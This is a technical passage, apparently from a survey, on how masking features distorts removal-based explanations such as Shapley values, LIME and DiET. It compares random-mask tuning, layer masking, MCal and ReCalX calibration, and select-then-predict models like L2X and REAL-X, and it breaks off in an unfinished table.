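Removing x₁ lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.5, and removing x₂ changes nothing, so the Shapley values are 0.4 and 0. Training pushes the model toward answering 0.5 when x₁ is missing, because any other answer has a higher average loss. If it kept answering 0.9, it would be wrong about half the time and its average loss would be 1.204, compared with 0.693 for answering 0.5.

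Training on random masks also fixes the three-feature model, f(x) = sigmoid(3x₁ + c(1 − x₃²)), without a search. The masks remove x₃ regularly, regardless of how the model reacts, so c always gets the gradient that DiET's search could fail to supply, and c falls to zero. If the features are independent and take both values equally often, the model then outputs the correct conditional probability under all eight masks.

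The derivation assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit every group. A real network shares its capacity among 2^d masks and learns little about those that rarely come up. The stand-in must also be distinguishable from real data. If a blacked-out patch looks like a patch of night sky, the group contains both masked images and images of real night sky, and the model learns a blend of the two. A mask token avoids this because it never occurs in ordinary text.

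### Masks that give away the class

Masks need to be independent of the input because a mask can itself carry information. Suppose that in the two-feature example a selector looks at x₁ and keeps only x₂ when x₁ = 1, and nothing when x₁ = 0. A model trained on these masks will learn to output 0.9 for class 1 whenever it receives x₂ alone. The feature x₂ then seems sufficient for a confident prediction even though it is a coin flip, because the model is responding to the mask. Under random masks, x₂ appears alone equally often for both values of x₁, so seeing it alone gives no information about the class. A model trained this way outputs 0.5 for x₂ alone, even if an explanation method later chooses the mask based on x₁.

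ROAR has this weakness because an attribution method chooses what to remove from its training images. The outline of the removed region may reveal the object that was there. A fixed fill colour probably makes the outline easier to detect, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) cites three studies that identified pitfalls in ROAR's use of a fixed value.

In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) report what looks like such a leak. They removed the patches that each explanation method ranked highest and measured how fast accuracy fell on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. With a classifier tuned on random masks, accuracy fell fastest under their own Shapley-based method. When they retrained the classifier as in ROAR, several rival methods overtook theirs. They then retrained without positional embeddings, the values that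 tell a vision transformer where each patch belongs, and their method led again when only a few patches were missing. The first retrained network had apparently used the positions of the missing patches to help identify the class.

DiET's masks also depend on the image, so the independence argument does not apply to it. DiET trains the model to keep its output the same under the mask it has found, whereas random masking trains the model to change its output by exactly as much as the lost information warrants. In the two-feature example, the output should drop to 0.5 when the model loses x₁. DiET never trains for this, because it uses only masks that are supposed to keep x₁.

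Using random masks with DiET's loss would not train the model to output 0.5 when x₁ is masked either, because that loss uses absolute differences. The model's output for class 1 on the intact input was 0.9 in half of these cases and 0.1 in the other half. Any output from 0.1 to 0.9 is on average 0.4 away from these two values, so all of them give the same loss.

### Labels or the original model's outputs

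One can also tune on random masks without labels. Covert and colleagues start from a trained classifier f₀ and tune a copy g to reproduce its predictions for intact images when patches are missing:

min_g E_x E_m [ KL( f₀(x) ‖ g(x_m) ) ]

The derivation is the same as before, except that the original model's probabilities replace the label. The optimum is g*(x_m) = E[ f₀(x) | x_S ], the original model's average prediction over inputs that share the kept features. This is the v(S) that Lundberg and Lee defined for SHAP and that KernelSHAP only approximates.

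The two targets coincide if the original model already outputs the true p(y | x). Otherwise they can lead to different explanations. Suppose the original model in the two-feature example ignores x₁ and always outputs 0.5. Tuning on labels would teach the model to use x₁, and the explanation would give x₁ a score of 0.4 even though the original model doesn't use it. Tuning on the original model's outputs would keep every output at 0.5 and every score at zero.

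The recipes for text use labels. They mask inputs during the fine-tuning that turns a general pretrained network into a classifier, and the resulting classifier can be the one that people use. Relying on labels is therefore less of a limitation for somebody training a new classifier than for somebody who already has one in use and wants to explain it.

### Counterfactual training

Hase and colleagues double every training batch by adding a copy of each text that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens (words or pieces of words). Ideally the copies would use masks from real explanations, but computing an explanation can take thousands of runs of the model, too many to repeat throughout training. Random masks take little compute and provide the independence that the derivation requires.

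They compared five ways of removing a token:

- setting the transformer's attention mask so that no other token can draw on it;
- replacing it with the special mask token;
- cutting it out, which shortens the text;
- replacing its embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) with zeros;
- filling the gap with words that a language model proposes and averaging the predictions.

To see how unfamiliar each kind of removal was to the models, they removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured how far accuracy fell. All five methods removed the same tokens, so any difference had to come from the manner of removal. They tested BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base, two small language models from the late 2010s, on SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled by sentiment.

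Without special training, the attention mask and the mask token did best. Zeroed embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT on SST-2. Filling the gaps with plausible words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, which counts against the view that realistic replacements solve the problem.

They then applied counterfactual training to BERT-Base on SNLI, using ten random seeds for each removal method except the last, which required too much computation to use in training. Accuracy under removal rose by as much as 22.9 points. The differences between removal methods nearly disappeared. The largest reported difference was 2.23 points, between the attention mask and zeroed embeddings with 80% of the tokens removed. This matches the derivation, since the ideal output p(y | x_S) depends only on the remaining tokens.

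However, accuracy measures familiarity only indirectly. A model trained on fragments may also learn regularities that help only when most of a sentence is missing, such as a word in one sentence that hints at the answer when the other sentence is unavailable. Part of the 22.9 points could come from this. Learning these regularities is legitimate under the target p(y | x_S), but it goes beyond getting used to a stand-in.

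The training masks also cover a narrower range than the tests require. The model trains on intact texts and on masked copies that keep at most half the tokens, but comprehensiveness is measured with 50%, 80%, 90% or 95% of the text remaining. The model therefore has to interpolate at 80%, 90% and 95%.

### Masked fine-tuning

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) close this gap by masking half of each batch and leaving the other half intact. They draw a separate masking rate between 0% and 100% for each masked text. They also use both an intact and a masked copy of the validation set, so that the decision to stop training depends on both kinds of input.

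The experiments use RoBERTa, in its base and large sizes, because it was pretrained to predict tokens hidden by a mask token. But this kind of pretraining usually hides only 12% or 15% of a text, and a model that is then fine-tuned on unmasked examples of a new task may lose its ability to handle the mask token. Masked fine-tuning therefore keeps the mask token in the training inputs.

Both halves of the batch were necessary. When Madsen and colleagues trained only on masked texts, the models performed worse on intact texts and training often failed to converge. With mixed batches, they found no drop in performance on intact texts, but as many as three out of five RoBERTa-large runs still failed to converge on two synthetic question-answering tasks.

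They checked the result in two ways. The simpler check masks the entire text, leaving only its length. The ideal output is then the overall class distribution, p(y), and the model should do at least as well as always guessing the most frequent class. Models trained only on intact texts fell below this baseline, which shows that the mask tokens were misleading them. Models trained with masks reached it. The check covers only one of the possible masks and depends only on which class the model ranks first, so a model that gave the majority class a probability of 99% would pass even if that class made up 60% of the data.

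The second check tests whether inputs masked according to an explanation are out-of-distribution for the model. Training masks are random, but masking based on an explanation removes particular words, perhaps every adjective in a review, and such patterns may be rare among random masks. Madsen and colleagues therefore apply MaSF, a statistical test from computer vision. It records the distribution of the model's internal values on a randomly masked validation set. For each test input masked according to an explanation, it then measures how extreme each internal value is relative to that distribution, and it combines the results into a single p-value for the whole test set. A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence that the masked inputs are out-of-distribution.

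After masked fine-tuning, the test rejected almost no masked inputs, whichever attribution method was used to choose the words. Among the few exceptions was bAbI-2, a synthetic task, where it rejected fully masked inputs even though the model handled them correctly. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a limitation of the test, since few validation texts have all their tokens masked. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the test did not clearly reject masked inputs even for the model without masked fine-tuning. They suspect that the training set of 7,542 examples was too small to make the model forget the mask token entirely.

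A pass means only that the test found no difference, which does not prove that none exists. The test also doesn't measure whether the outputs are correct. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge both limits and interpret the test alongside the accuracy results. Still, they tested an assumption that Hooker, Hase, Vafa and their colleagues had all made.

### Image models with patches missing

Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet-50 that had misclassified damaged photographs as crossword puzzles, blacking out a random half of the patches and leaving the other settings unchanged. This borrows the idea of ROAR, but because the patches are chosen at random, the network can't learn from the outline of the removed area. The new network kept its predictions far more often than the original as patches were removed. Strictly speaking, it replaces the original rather than being tuned from it, and Jain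 and colleagues warn that findings about it might not hold for the original.

The same fine-tuning barely changed ViT-S, a small vision transformer. For this model, removing patches meant dropping them from the input altogether, and it kept most of its predictions even before fine-tuning. The paper concludes that retraining is important for convolutional networks but unnecessary for vision transformers that can drop patches.

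Covert and colleagues reached a different conclusion a few months later. They used ViT-Base, a larger vision transformer, and hid the missing patches by blocking attention to them, which has nearly the same effect as dropping them. During tuning, they drew the number of visible patches uniformly from 0 to all 196 and picked the patches at random. They tested on ImageNette, X-rays of bones and joints, and photographs of pets, measuring the divergence between the original prediction for the whole image and the prediction for the visible patches.

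With less than a quarter of the patches missing, most methods did well even without tuning. As more were removed, the untuned models' predictions moved further from the original ones, even with attention blocking. The tuned models' predictions stayed closest throughout. Tuning with zeroed patches worked about as well as tuning with blocked attention, which matches Hase and colleagues' result for text.

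The tuned models had an advantage in this comparison because tuning minimises the same divergence that is used to evaluate them. The measure is still informative, because the average divergence is lowest when the model outputs E[ f₀(x) | x_S ], so a lower value means a better approximation of removal. Covert and colleagues also report similar results for accuracy.

Differences in masking may explain part of the disagreement. Jain and colleagues trained with half the patches missing, so their retrained transformer was not trained on images with 80% or 90% of the patches missing, where Covert and colleagues saw the largest benefit. Jain and colleagues also counted only changes in the top label, but a model's confidence can become very inaccurate even when its label stays the same. Shapley values use that confidence, often with most of the input missing, so the case for tuning a vision transformer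 before computing them looks stronger than Jain and colleagues' result suggests.

### Language models that generate text

Unlike a classifier, which makes one prediction per text, a generative model makes one for every word. Vafa and colleagues explain each prediction with a rationale, the smallest set of earlier words from which the model would still predict the same next word. In a sentence about a court that rejected a challenge to the constitutionality of the death penalty, GPT-2 needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality". They find rationales with a greedy search that starts with no words, repeatedly adds the one that most raises the probability of the target word, and stops once the target is the top prediction.

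Every step of this search runs the model on a context with words missing. Averaging the model's predictions over every way to fill the gaps is impractical, since ten missing words and a vocabulary of 50,000 give 50,000¹⁰ combinations. Vafa and colleagues instead fine-tune the model with word dropout, which trains it to predict the next word when random subsets of the earlier words are hidden. They mix this with ordinary training on complete text.

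If each word is kept or dropped with equal probability, nearly every subset of a 1,000-word context contains between 450 and 550 words, so the model is never trained on the handful of words that make up a rationale. Vafa and colleagues therefore vary the subset size, as Covert and colleagues do for image patches.

The first test used an artificial language in which the right answer can be computed. Each string has 17 random binary digits, an equals sign, and a final digit that gives the majority. A model that has seen only three digits, all ones, should give a final 1 a probability of 0.788, which is the chance that at least six of the 14 hidden digits are also ones. Two small models predicted complete strings equally well, but only the one trained with word dropout gave probabilities close to the correct ones for partial strings. The other model's probabilities did not reflect the uncertainty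 about the hidden digits.

GPT-2 had a similar fault on real language. When it was given only the word "the", anywhere except at the start of the sequence, it predicted another "the" as the most likely next word. Fine-tuning with word dropout largely removed this fault. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large this way on a single graphics processor, and they used the same method on a translation model.

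GPT-2 is a 2019 model, far smaller than the language models of 2026, so the result shows that the method can work for generative models but not how well it scales. Madsen and colleagues restrict their own method to models with a pretrained mask token and expect that adding one to a generative model will be harder. They suggest masking random input tokens in an extra round of pretraining while the model still predicts the next word, or telling an instruction-tuned model in the prompt that some of the text is redacted. Prompting would not change the weights, but the model would have to follow an instruction to ignore the gaps, with no training objective that makes p(y | x_S) the best answer.

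## Leaving the network unchanged and correcting the removal or the output

Fine-tuning is not always possible or wanted. A company may sell access to a language model's outputs but keep its weights secret, and a hospital that has approved one classifier may not want an explanation of a different one. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that a retrained network is only a surrogate for the original. The alternative is to keep the weights and replace the removed feature with something less misleading, remove it without a replacement, or correct the outputs afterwards.

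### Better stand-ins

The simplest change is to replace black with the dataset's average colour, a grey. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested both colours by removing random patches of 16 by 16 pixels from the inputs of a ResNet-50. Its ImageNet accuracy, averaged over all levels of removal, was only a little higher with grey patches (0.240) than with black ones (0.181). On medical images, Sridhar and colleagues found that using the average colour lowered their measure of missingness bias from 0.170 to 0.097 on chest X-rays but raised it from 0.187 to 0.420 on slides of breast tissue.

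Blurring keeps the image closer to a real photograph, but only because it removes less. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that a network may be insensitive to blur and still rely heavily on the blurred region. A small change in output therefore doesn't show that the region was unimportant.

Filling the gap with realistic content is, in principle, an exact solution. Write x_S for the kept features and r for possible values of the removed ones. Then

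E[ f(x) | x_S ] = Σ_r p(r | x_S) f(x_S, r)

Each term on the right evaluates the original model on a complete and plausible input. The sum is the v(S) that Lundberg and Lee defined for SHAP, and the output that Covert and colleagues train their tuned model to produce. With a perfect model of p(r | x_S), the classifier would not need fine-tuning.

Nobody has a perfect way to replace removed features. Sridhar and colleagues warn that realistic replacements can introduce artefacts, and Balasubramanian and Feizi add that generative models are expensive to train and may redraw the feature that was removed. For example, if a dog's snout is masked, the model will most likely fill the gap with another snout.

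Whether this last point is a fault depends on what the explanation is meant to show. If the rest of the dog makes the snout predictable, removing the snout loses little information, and the average output should barely change. But if the network uses only the snout, that small change will mislead someone who wants to know which features the network uses. A model tuned to output E[ f(x) | x_S ] has the same limitation.

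The evidence against averaging comes mainly from text, where Hase and colleagues found it regularly more than 10 points less accurate than the best simple option. They averaged over ten completions per text, which did slightly better than 25, 50 or 100 on part of one dataset. Even with only ten, the method was over ten times slower than the others.

The comparison was uneven, however. For the simple methods, Hase and colleagues drew ten random masks per text and took a majority vote over the predictions, but for averaging they used only one mask to save computation. With 80% of the tokens removed, each token has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of surviving in at least one of ten masks, so the vote drew on most of the text while averaging used only a fifth. This difference may explain part of the 10-point gap, which makes the result weaker evidence against realistic replacements.

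### Dropping patches from a vision transformer

A convolutional network slides its filters over a complete grid of pixels, so every position needs a value. A vision transformer instead turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The tokens exchange information through attention, in which each one takes a weighted average over the others. If s_ij is the score that patch i computes for patch j, and m_j is 1 for a kept patch and 0 for a removed one, the weight is

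a_ij = m_j exp(s_ij) / Σ_l m_l exp(s_il)

A removed patch gets no weight, and the weights of the remaining patches still add up to 1. Leaving the patch's token out of the input has the same effect, and neither method needs a replacement for the patch.

Jain and colleagues tested this on ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, about the size of the ResNet-50 that misclassified masked photographs as crosswords. After they dropped a random half of the patches, ViT-S still spread its predictions almost evenly over the ImageNet classes. Most labels stayed the same, and those that changed were still related to the original. For example, the flatworm was relabeled as a sea slug.

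LIME also worked better on ViT-S. In the top-k test, the model's predictions changed fastest when the patches removed were those ranked highest by its own LIME explanation. Using the explanation from an identical network trained from another seed came second, while using the ResNet's explanation or a random ranking had little effect. Retraining ViT-S with half the patches missing hardly changed this pattern. Jain and colleagues also report that the ViT-S explanations agreed perfectly across the eight stand-in colours, but this was guaranteed because dropping a patch involves no colour.

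These results make a good case against tuning vision transformers, but Covert and colleagues found that tuning a larger vision transformer helped when most patches were missing. Some of the advantage over the ResNet may also come from the architecture rather than from dropping patches. Balasubramanian and Feizi cite earlier work in which vision transformers kept up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the image blacked out at random.

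For text, attention blocking was among the best of the simple methods, but it did not remove the need for tuning. Unlike cutting a word out, it leaves the other words in their original positions. With RoBERTa on film reviews, cutting was up to 4.72 points less accurate than blocking. Even with attention blocking, counterfactual training made BERT much more tolerant of removal. The network may no longer receive a strange replacement for each removed word, but a sentence missing most of its words is still unlike those it was trained on.

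### Masking every layer of a convolutional network

Balasubramanian and Feizi wanted something similar for convolutional networks. Their method, layer masking, runs the network only on the visible part of the image. It carries the mask from layer to layer alongside the image's activations, the values that each layer computes. A convolution g with a filter k cells wide becomes

(x, m) → ( g(Pad_k(x, m)), MaxPool_k(m) )

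Filters at the edge of the mask are difficult to handle because they cover both visible and hidden cells. Discarding their outputs would shrink the visible region at every layer until nothing remained, but filling the hidden side with zeros creates a sharp boundary that seems to trigger edge-detecting filters. The Pad step therefore fills a border k cells wide, working outwards from the visible region and giving each hidden cell the average of its visible neighbours. The MaxPool step marks an output cell as visible if any cell under the filter was visible. Near the end of the network, where an ordinary ResNet averages over the whole image, layer masking averages over only the visible cells.

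This helped far more than changing the fill colour. When random patches were removed from the ResNet-50's input images, its average accuracy was 0.577, compared with 0.240 when the patches were filled with grey. The network kept more than 70% accuracy with half of the image removed.

Layer masking also improved LIME. On 512 images divided into square patches, Balasubramanian and Feizi greyed out the 20 patches that each explanation ranked highest. Accuracy fell to 0.334 when LIME had used layer masking, to 0.609 when it had used grey and to 0.701 when it had used black. This is fairly strong evidence for layer masking, because the test itself removed patches with grey, which should have given grey the advantage. They also report that the explanations overlapped more with the outlines of the objects. This is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because a network may rely on the background.

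Another experiment by Balasubramanian and Feizi, directly relevant to tuning, tested whether a mask's shape reveals the class. For example, a black shape cut out exactly along the edge of a pair of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. They compared accuracy after masking the object with accuracy after breaking the same mask into four pieces and moving them to opposite corners. If the outline reveals the class, accuracy with the intact mask should be higher than it would otherwise be. Of the three methods, layer masking had the lowest accuracy with intact masks and the highest with broken ones, which suggests that it leaked the least information through the mask's shape.

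They repeated this with a ResNet-50 whose training had included images with grey regions. The network tolerated grey patches very well, but it still seemed to use the outline for classes such as sunglasses and megaliths. Training on random masks is supposed to prevent this, but random patches or rectangles rarely produce an outline shaped like a pair of sunglasses, so the training does little to teach the network to ignore one.

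Layer masking also has drawbacks. It requires rewriting each type of layer, and even with masking, the ResNet-50 tolerated removal less well than a vision transformer did. The hidden pixels cannot affect the output, but the network still has to process irregular shapes that were absent from its training data.

### Correcting the output with MCal

The cheapest proposal leaves both the network and the removal alone. Sridhar and colleagues, who published MCal at the ICLR conference in 2026, argue that missingness bias is often a superficial artefact of the model's outputs. Their method needs only the logits, the raw scores that a classifier produces before converting them into probabilities. For a model with m classes, MCal passes the logits z through an affine map,

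R(z) = Wz + b,

where W is an m-by-m matrix and b a list of m numbers. This makes m² + m parameters, or 20 for the four classes of the brain scans. MCal fits them by minimising

L(W, b) = E_(x, x′) CrossEntropy( R(f(x′)), Class(f(x)) )

Here x′ is a masked copy of x, and Class(f(x)) is the class that the frozen model predicts for the intact input. The objective rewards a correction that recovers this prediction from the masked input's logits, so it requires no true labels.

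The objective is convex, which means that it has no local minimum worse than the global one. To see why, write u = Wz + b and let c be the target class. The loss for one example is

−u_c + log Σ_k exp(u_k)

The first term is linear in u and the second is convex. Since u is an affine function of W and b, the loss is convex in those parameters too.

Sridhar and colleagues conclude that training always converges to the same optimal solution, but this claim is too strong. They fit a separate corrector for each removal rate (the share of features removed), including a rate of zero. At that rate, the target is the class with the largest logit, so multiplying all the logits by an ever larger number brings the loss ever closer to zero. There is therefore no finite optimum, and training stops only because it runs for a fixed 5,000 steps. The corrector pushes the confidence on intact inputs towards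 100%, whatever the original model's confidence was. Using the original model's probabilities as the target, as Covert and colleagues do when they tune, would avoid this.

Training MCal took at most five seconds in the timing runs that Sridhar and colleagues report. The matrix W grows quickly with the number of classes, reaching about a million parameters for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they recommend regularisation or a diagonal W to prevent overfitting.

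They also tried MCal on GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model whose weights are secret. In a medical exam question, the corrected explanation gave more weight to "hematuria", a symptom relevant to the answer, and less to the anatomical term "suprapubic". They note that medical experts still need to check this. MCal cannot be used if a provider withholds the logits.

### How MCal compares with retraining

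Sridhar and colleagues compared the methods on eight medical datasets. They used a vision transformer (ViT-B16) for brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue slides; Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for two sets of exam questions; and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, for three sets of tabular records. The table gives their measure of bias (lower is supposed to be better), which is the divergence between the classes predicted for masked and intact inputs.

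| Dataset | Unchanged model | Other stand-in | Built-in removal | Retraining | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.150 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| Tissue slides | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.154 | 0.0219 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA questions | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.027 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA questions | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.0090 |
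| PhysioNet records | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.081 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 |
| Breast cancer records | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.213 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |
| Heart-rate records from pregnancies | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.285 | 0.0066 | 0.0034 |

MCal has the lowest value on every dataset except the brain scans, where retraining did about eleven times better than MCal. Built-in removal, which for the vision transformer means attention masking, made little difference on any of the three image datasets, in contrast to what Jain and colleagues found on ImageNet. For XGBoost, built-in removal means the software's own handling of missing values, and it made the bias worse on two of the three datasets. XGBoost learns which branch of a tree to follow for a missing value from gaps in its training data, and the data here may have contained few gaps. The "other stand-in" column is hard to interpret for the tabular records, because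 the paper describes filling in the mean for both that column and the unchanged model, yet the values differ.

The comparison between MCal and retraining was not quite fair. The vision results use 16 correctors, each specialised for one removal rate, against a single retrained model. That model was trained with each feature removed with probability 1/2, so most of its training inputs were missing about half of their features. Sridhar and colleagues acknowledge that a single corrector typically does worse than retraining. When they trained longer on the tabular data, retraining also sometimes beat MCal. On MedQA, the retrained Llama was slightly worse than the original model, so that retraining recipe was a weak baseline.

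A larger problem is that the measure compares only how often each class comes first, so it can penalise correct behaviour as well as miss flips that cancel out. Suppose 60% of scans show a tumour. With the whole scan hidden, the best guess is always "tumor", but the measure would then be log(1/0.6), or 0.51, worse than any value in the table. A method can also get a low score by reproducing the usual mix of classes, even if it assigns them to the wrong scans.

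Accuracy is more informative. Sridhar and colleagues report that correction maintained or improved accuracy at every removal rate, which merely reshuffling the classes would not do. But they compare MCal with retraining only on the bias measure.

They also tested LIME and SHAP on the brain scans, using a single corrector. Sufficiency fell, which is an improvement, but comprehensiveness fell too. They interpret the drop in comprehensiveness as greater robustness, although a lower score is usually considered worse. Both scores would also fall if the model became less sensitive to every kind of removal, so the result does not establish that the ranking of features improved.

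### What a correction cannot restore

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, provide a way to test whether the bias is superficial. They study whether models are calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are right about 80% of the time. They found that common image and tabular classifiers are badly calibrated on masked inputs.

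They define the predictive power V(S) of a set of features as the reduction in log loss when the model receives those features instead of a fully masked input. It splits into three parts:

V(S) = KL( p(y) ‖ f_∅ ) + I( f_S ; Y ) − CE( f_S )

Here f_∅ is the output for a fully masked input, and f_S is the output when only the features in S remain. The first term is zero if the fully masked output equals the overall class frequencies. The middle term, the mutual information, measures how much knowing the output reduces uncertainty about the label Y. CE is the calibration error, the average divergence between the predicted probabilities and the true label frequencies among inputs that receive the same output.

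A correction of the output can remove the first and last terms, but it cannot increase the middle one. For any fixed mask and any map R,

I( R(f_S) ; Y ) ≤ I( f_S ; Y ) ≤ I( x_S ; Y )

If a masked scan with a visible tumour and a masked healthy scan produce the same logits, no map applied to those logits can separate the two scans. The bias is therefore superficial only to the extent that the evidence still reaches the logits. The accuracy gains from MCal suggest that some of it does, but they do not show how much is lost. Tuning changes the network, so it can bring the middle quantity closer to the one on the right.

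Decker and colleagues' method, ReCalX, divides the logits by a temperature T, using a different T for each range of removal rates. They fit the temperatures on 200 validation examples, with ten masked copies at each level. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident without changing the order of the classes. ReCalX therefore preserves all the information in the output, but the brain scan that masking turned from "tumor" to "healthy" would stay "healthy". The bias measure cannot show any benefit either, because it counts only the top class. In Sridhar and colleagues' comparison, ordinary temperature scaling left the value for the breast cancer records unchanged at 0.102.

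Across tabular datasets and ImageNet models, Decker and colleagues report more robust explanations that better identify the globally important features. They also prove that, with 95% probability, the mean squared difference between a single explanation and the ideal one is at most twice the largest calibration error plus 4.9. This bound guarantees very little, because Shapley values for a class probability lie between −1 and 1, so the mean squared difference can never exceed 4.

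Another limit is that a corrector chosen by removal rate has to return the same answer whenever the logit and the removal rate are the same, even if the correct outputs differ. This happens with the three-feature model, f(x) = sigmoid(3x₁ + 6(1 − x₃²)). Suppose that the labels follow the model's probabilities on real data, and that the features are independent and take the values −1 and 1 equally often. Setting x₃ to 0 in the input (−1, 1, 1) gives a logit of 3, and so does setting x₂ to 0 in the input (1, 1, 1). Both remove one of the three features, but the correct output is 0.047 for the first and 0.953 for the second.

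The table shows how much removing each feature changes the output for (−1, 1, 1). The third column uses a temperature of about 3.8, the best single value for inputs with one feature missing. The fourth allows any function of the logit at that removal rate.

| Feature removed | No correction | Best temperature | Best possible function | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.453 | 0.453 | 0.453 | 0.453 |
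| x₂ | 0 | 0.264 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0.905 | 0.641 | 0.453 | 0 |

The temperature reduces the false score of x₃, but x₃ still ranks first. The temperature also gives x₂ a score it did not have before, because masking now lowers the output's confidence even when it removes nothing relevant. The best possible function still ranks x₃ equal with x₁.

The logits in this example still contain the evidence, so subtracting 6 when x₃ is known to be missing gives the right answer. But this approach needs a separate correction for each mask, and while three features have only eight masks, an image of 196 patches has 2¹⁹⁶. Tuning corrects the output under every mask by lowering one weight from 6 to zero.

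## Building an interpretable model from the start

Tuning and output correction both begin with a network that is too complicated for anyone to follow. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that decisions about parole or medical treatment should rely on an inherently interpretable model instead of such a "black box".

Her main argument is that a post hoc explanation cannot be faithful to a black box on every input, because an explanation that was could replace the black box. If the explanation matches 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and users don't know when to trust it.

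Even an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs can attribute them to the wrong features. US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary model, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may use features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history, rather than race itself.

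This criticism applies most directly to methods that fit a second model, such as LIME. DiET instead tests its masks on the tuned model itself. But tuning a model to tolerate feature removal does not address Rudin's other objection, that highlighting part of an image shows which pixels matter but not how the network uses them. In her example, the highlighted regions of a dog photo look almost the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

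Rudin calls it a myth, at least for records with meaningful features, that interpretable models are less flexible and therefore less accurate. When she helped predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. She also reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether any high-stakes decision requires a black box.

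Bhalla and colleagues argue that the constraints often reduce accuracy. The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of data. Rudin's strongest evidence comes from structured records, whereas Bhalla and colleagues work with images, where Rudin concedes deep learning has brought major gains. She expects designers can build some interpretability into image models too.

### Linear models, additive models and small trees

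A linear model adds up weighted features, b + Σ wᵢxᵢ. An additive model replaces each product with a curve, b + Σ gᵢ(xᵢ), which people can plot and inspect. In this basic form, it cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. A small decision tree can represent interactions because later tests depend on the results of earlier ones, and the path through the tree explains the prediction.

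The three-feature model, f(x) = sigmoid(3x₁ + 6(1 − x₃²)), is additive. Its formula shows that x₃ contributes nothing to any real prediction, although the removal-based explanations ranked it first. The model does not tolerate feature removal, but it doesn't need to, because people can interpret it without removing any features.

### Select-then-predict models

Photographs and long texts rarely allow such simple formulas. A select-then-predict model keeps the flexibility of neural networks but restricts what one of them receives. A selector network reads the whole input and picks a few features, and a predictor network classifies the input from those features alone. Two well-known examples are L2X, from 2018, and INVASE, from 2019. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that both fit the same pattern. If g is the selector, which draws a mask m after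 reading x, and f is the predictor, training maximises

E_(x,y) E_(m∼g(·|x)) [ log f(x_m)_y − λ‖m‖₀ ]

The first term rewards the predictor for giving the correct label y a high probability. The second adds a penalty of λ for each feature kept. INVASE uses this penalty, while L2X limits the number of kept features to k. Once trained, the selector produces an explanation for a new input in a single pass.

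This design is appealing because the predictor cannot use a feature it never receives. However, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) point out in *B-cos LM* that the selector and the predictor are both still neural networks, so it remains unclear why the selector picked those features and how the predictor used them.

### How a selection can encode the class

Jethani and colleagues found that training the selector and the predictor together can cause a more serious fault, in which the two learn to encode the class in the choice of features.

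Suppose a dataset contains four equally common reviews. "The plot never bored me" and "The plot always convinced me" are positive, while "The plot always bored me" and "The plot never convinced me" are negative. The label depends on the third and fourth words together, and neither is informative alone, so a selection that accurately shows the evidence for the label keeps both.

But the selector could instead keep "The" for positive reviews and nothing for negative ones. The predictor soon learns that a visible "The" means positive. It is right every time and receives half a word on average, so this solution scores −λ/2, compared with −2λ for the intended one. Training therefore favors it for any positive λ, even though "The" appears in every review and doesn't describe the plot.

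Jethani and colleagues proved more generally that if the features determine the label with certainty and there are at least as many features as classes, the objective is highest when the selector keeps at most one feature per input. They also observed the problem in practice on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while its predictor received a single pixel of each image.

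The same cooperation can hide a feature that the prediction depends on. In three artificial datasets with eleven features each, the sign of the eleventh feature determines which group of the others produces the label. The selector can read the eleventh feature, keep the relevant group and drop the eleventh, because the predictor can infer its sign from the group it receives. Depending on the dataset, L2X kept the eleventh feature in only 24% to 62% of cases, and INVASE in 38% to 47%.

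A similar omission could matter in a hospital. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. Cardiac imaging might be the best guide to a patient's risk when troponin is abnormal, and a chest X-ray might be the best guide when it is normal. A select-then-predict model could highlight the right scan but leave troponin out of the explanation.

### REAL-X and EVAL-X

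REAL-X fixes this by training the predictor on random masks that keep each feature with probability 1/2. The selector still learns from the predictor's outputs, but the predictor never trains on the selector's masks, so it cannot learn to infer the label from which features the selector keeps. As with random-mask tuning, the predictor's best possible output is p(y | x_S).

In the example of the four reviews, such a predictor gives both classes 50% when it receives only "The". The code no longer pays:

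| Words kept | Score with joint training | Score with random masks |
|---|---|---|
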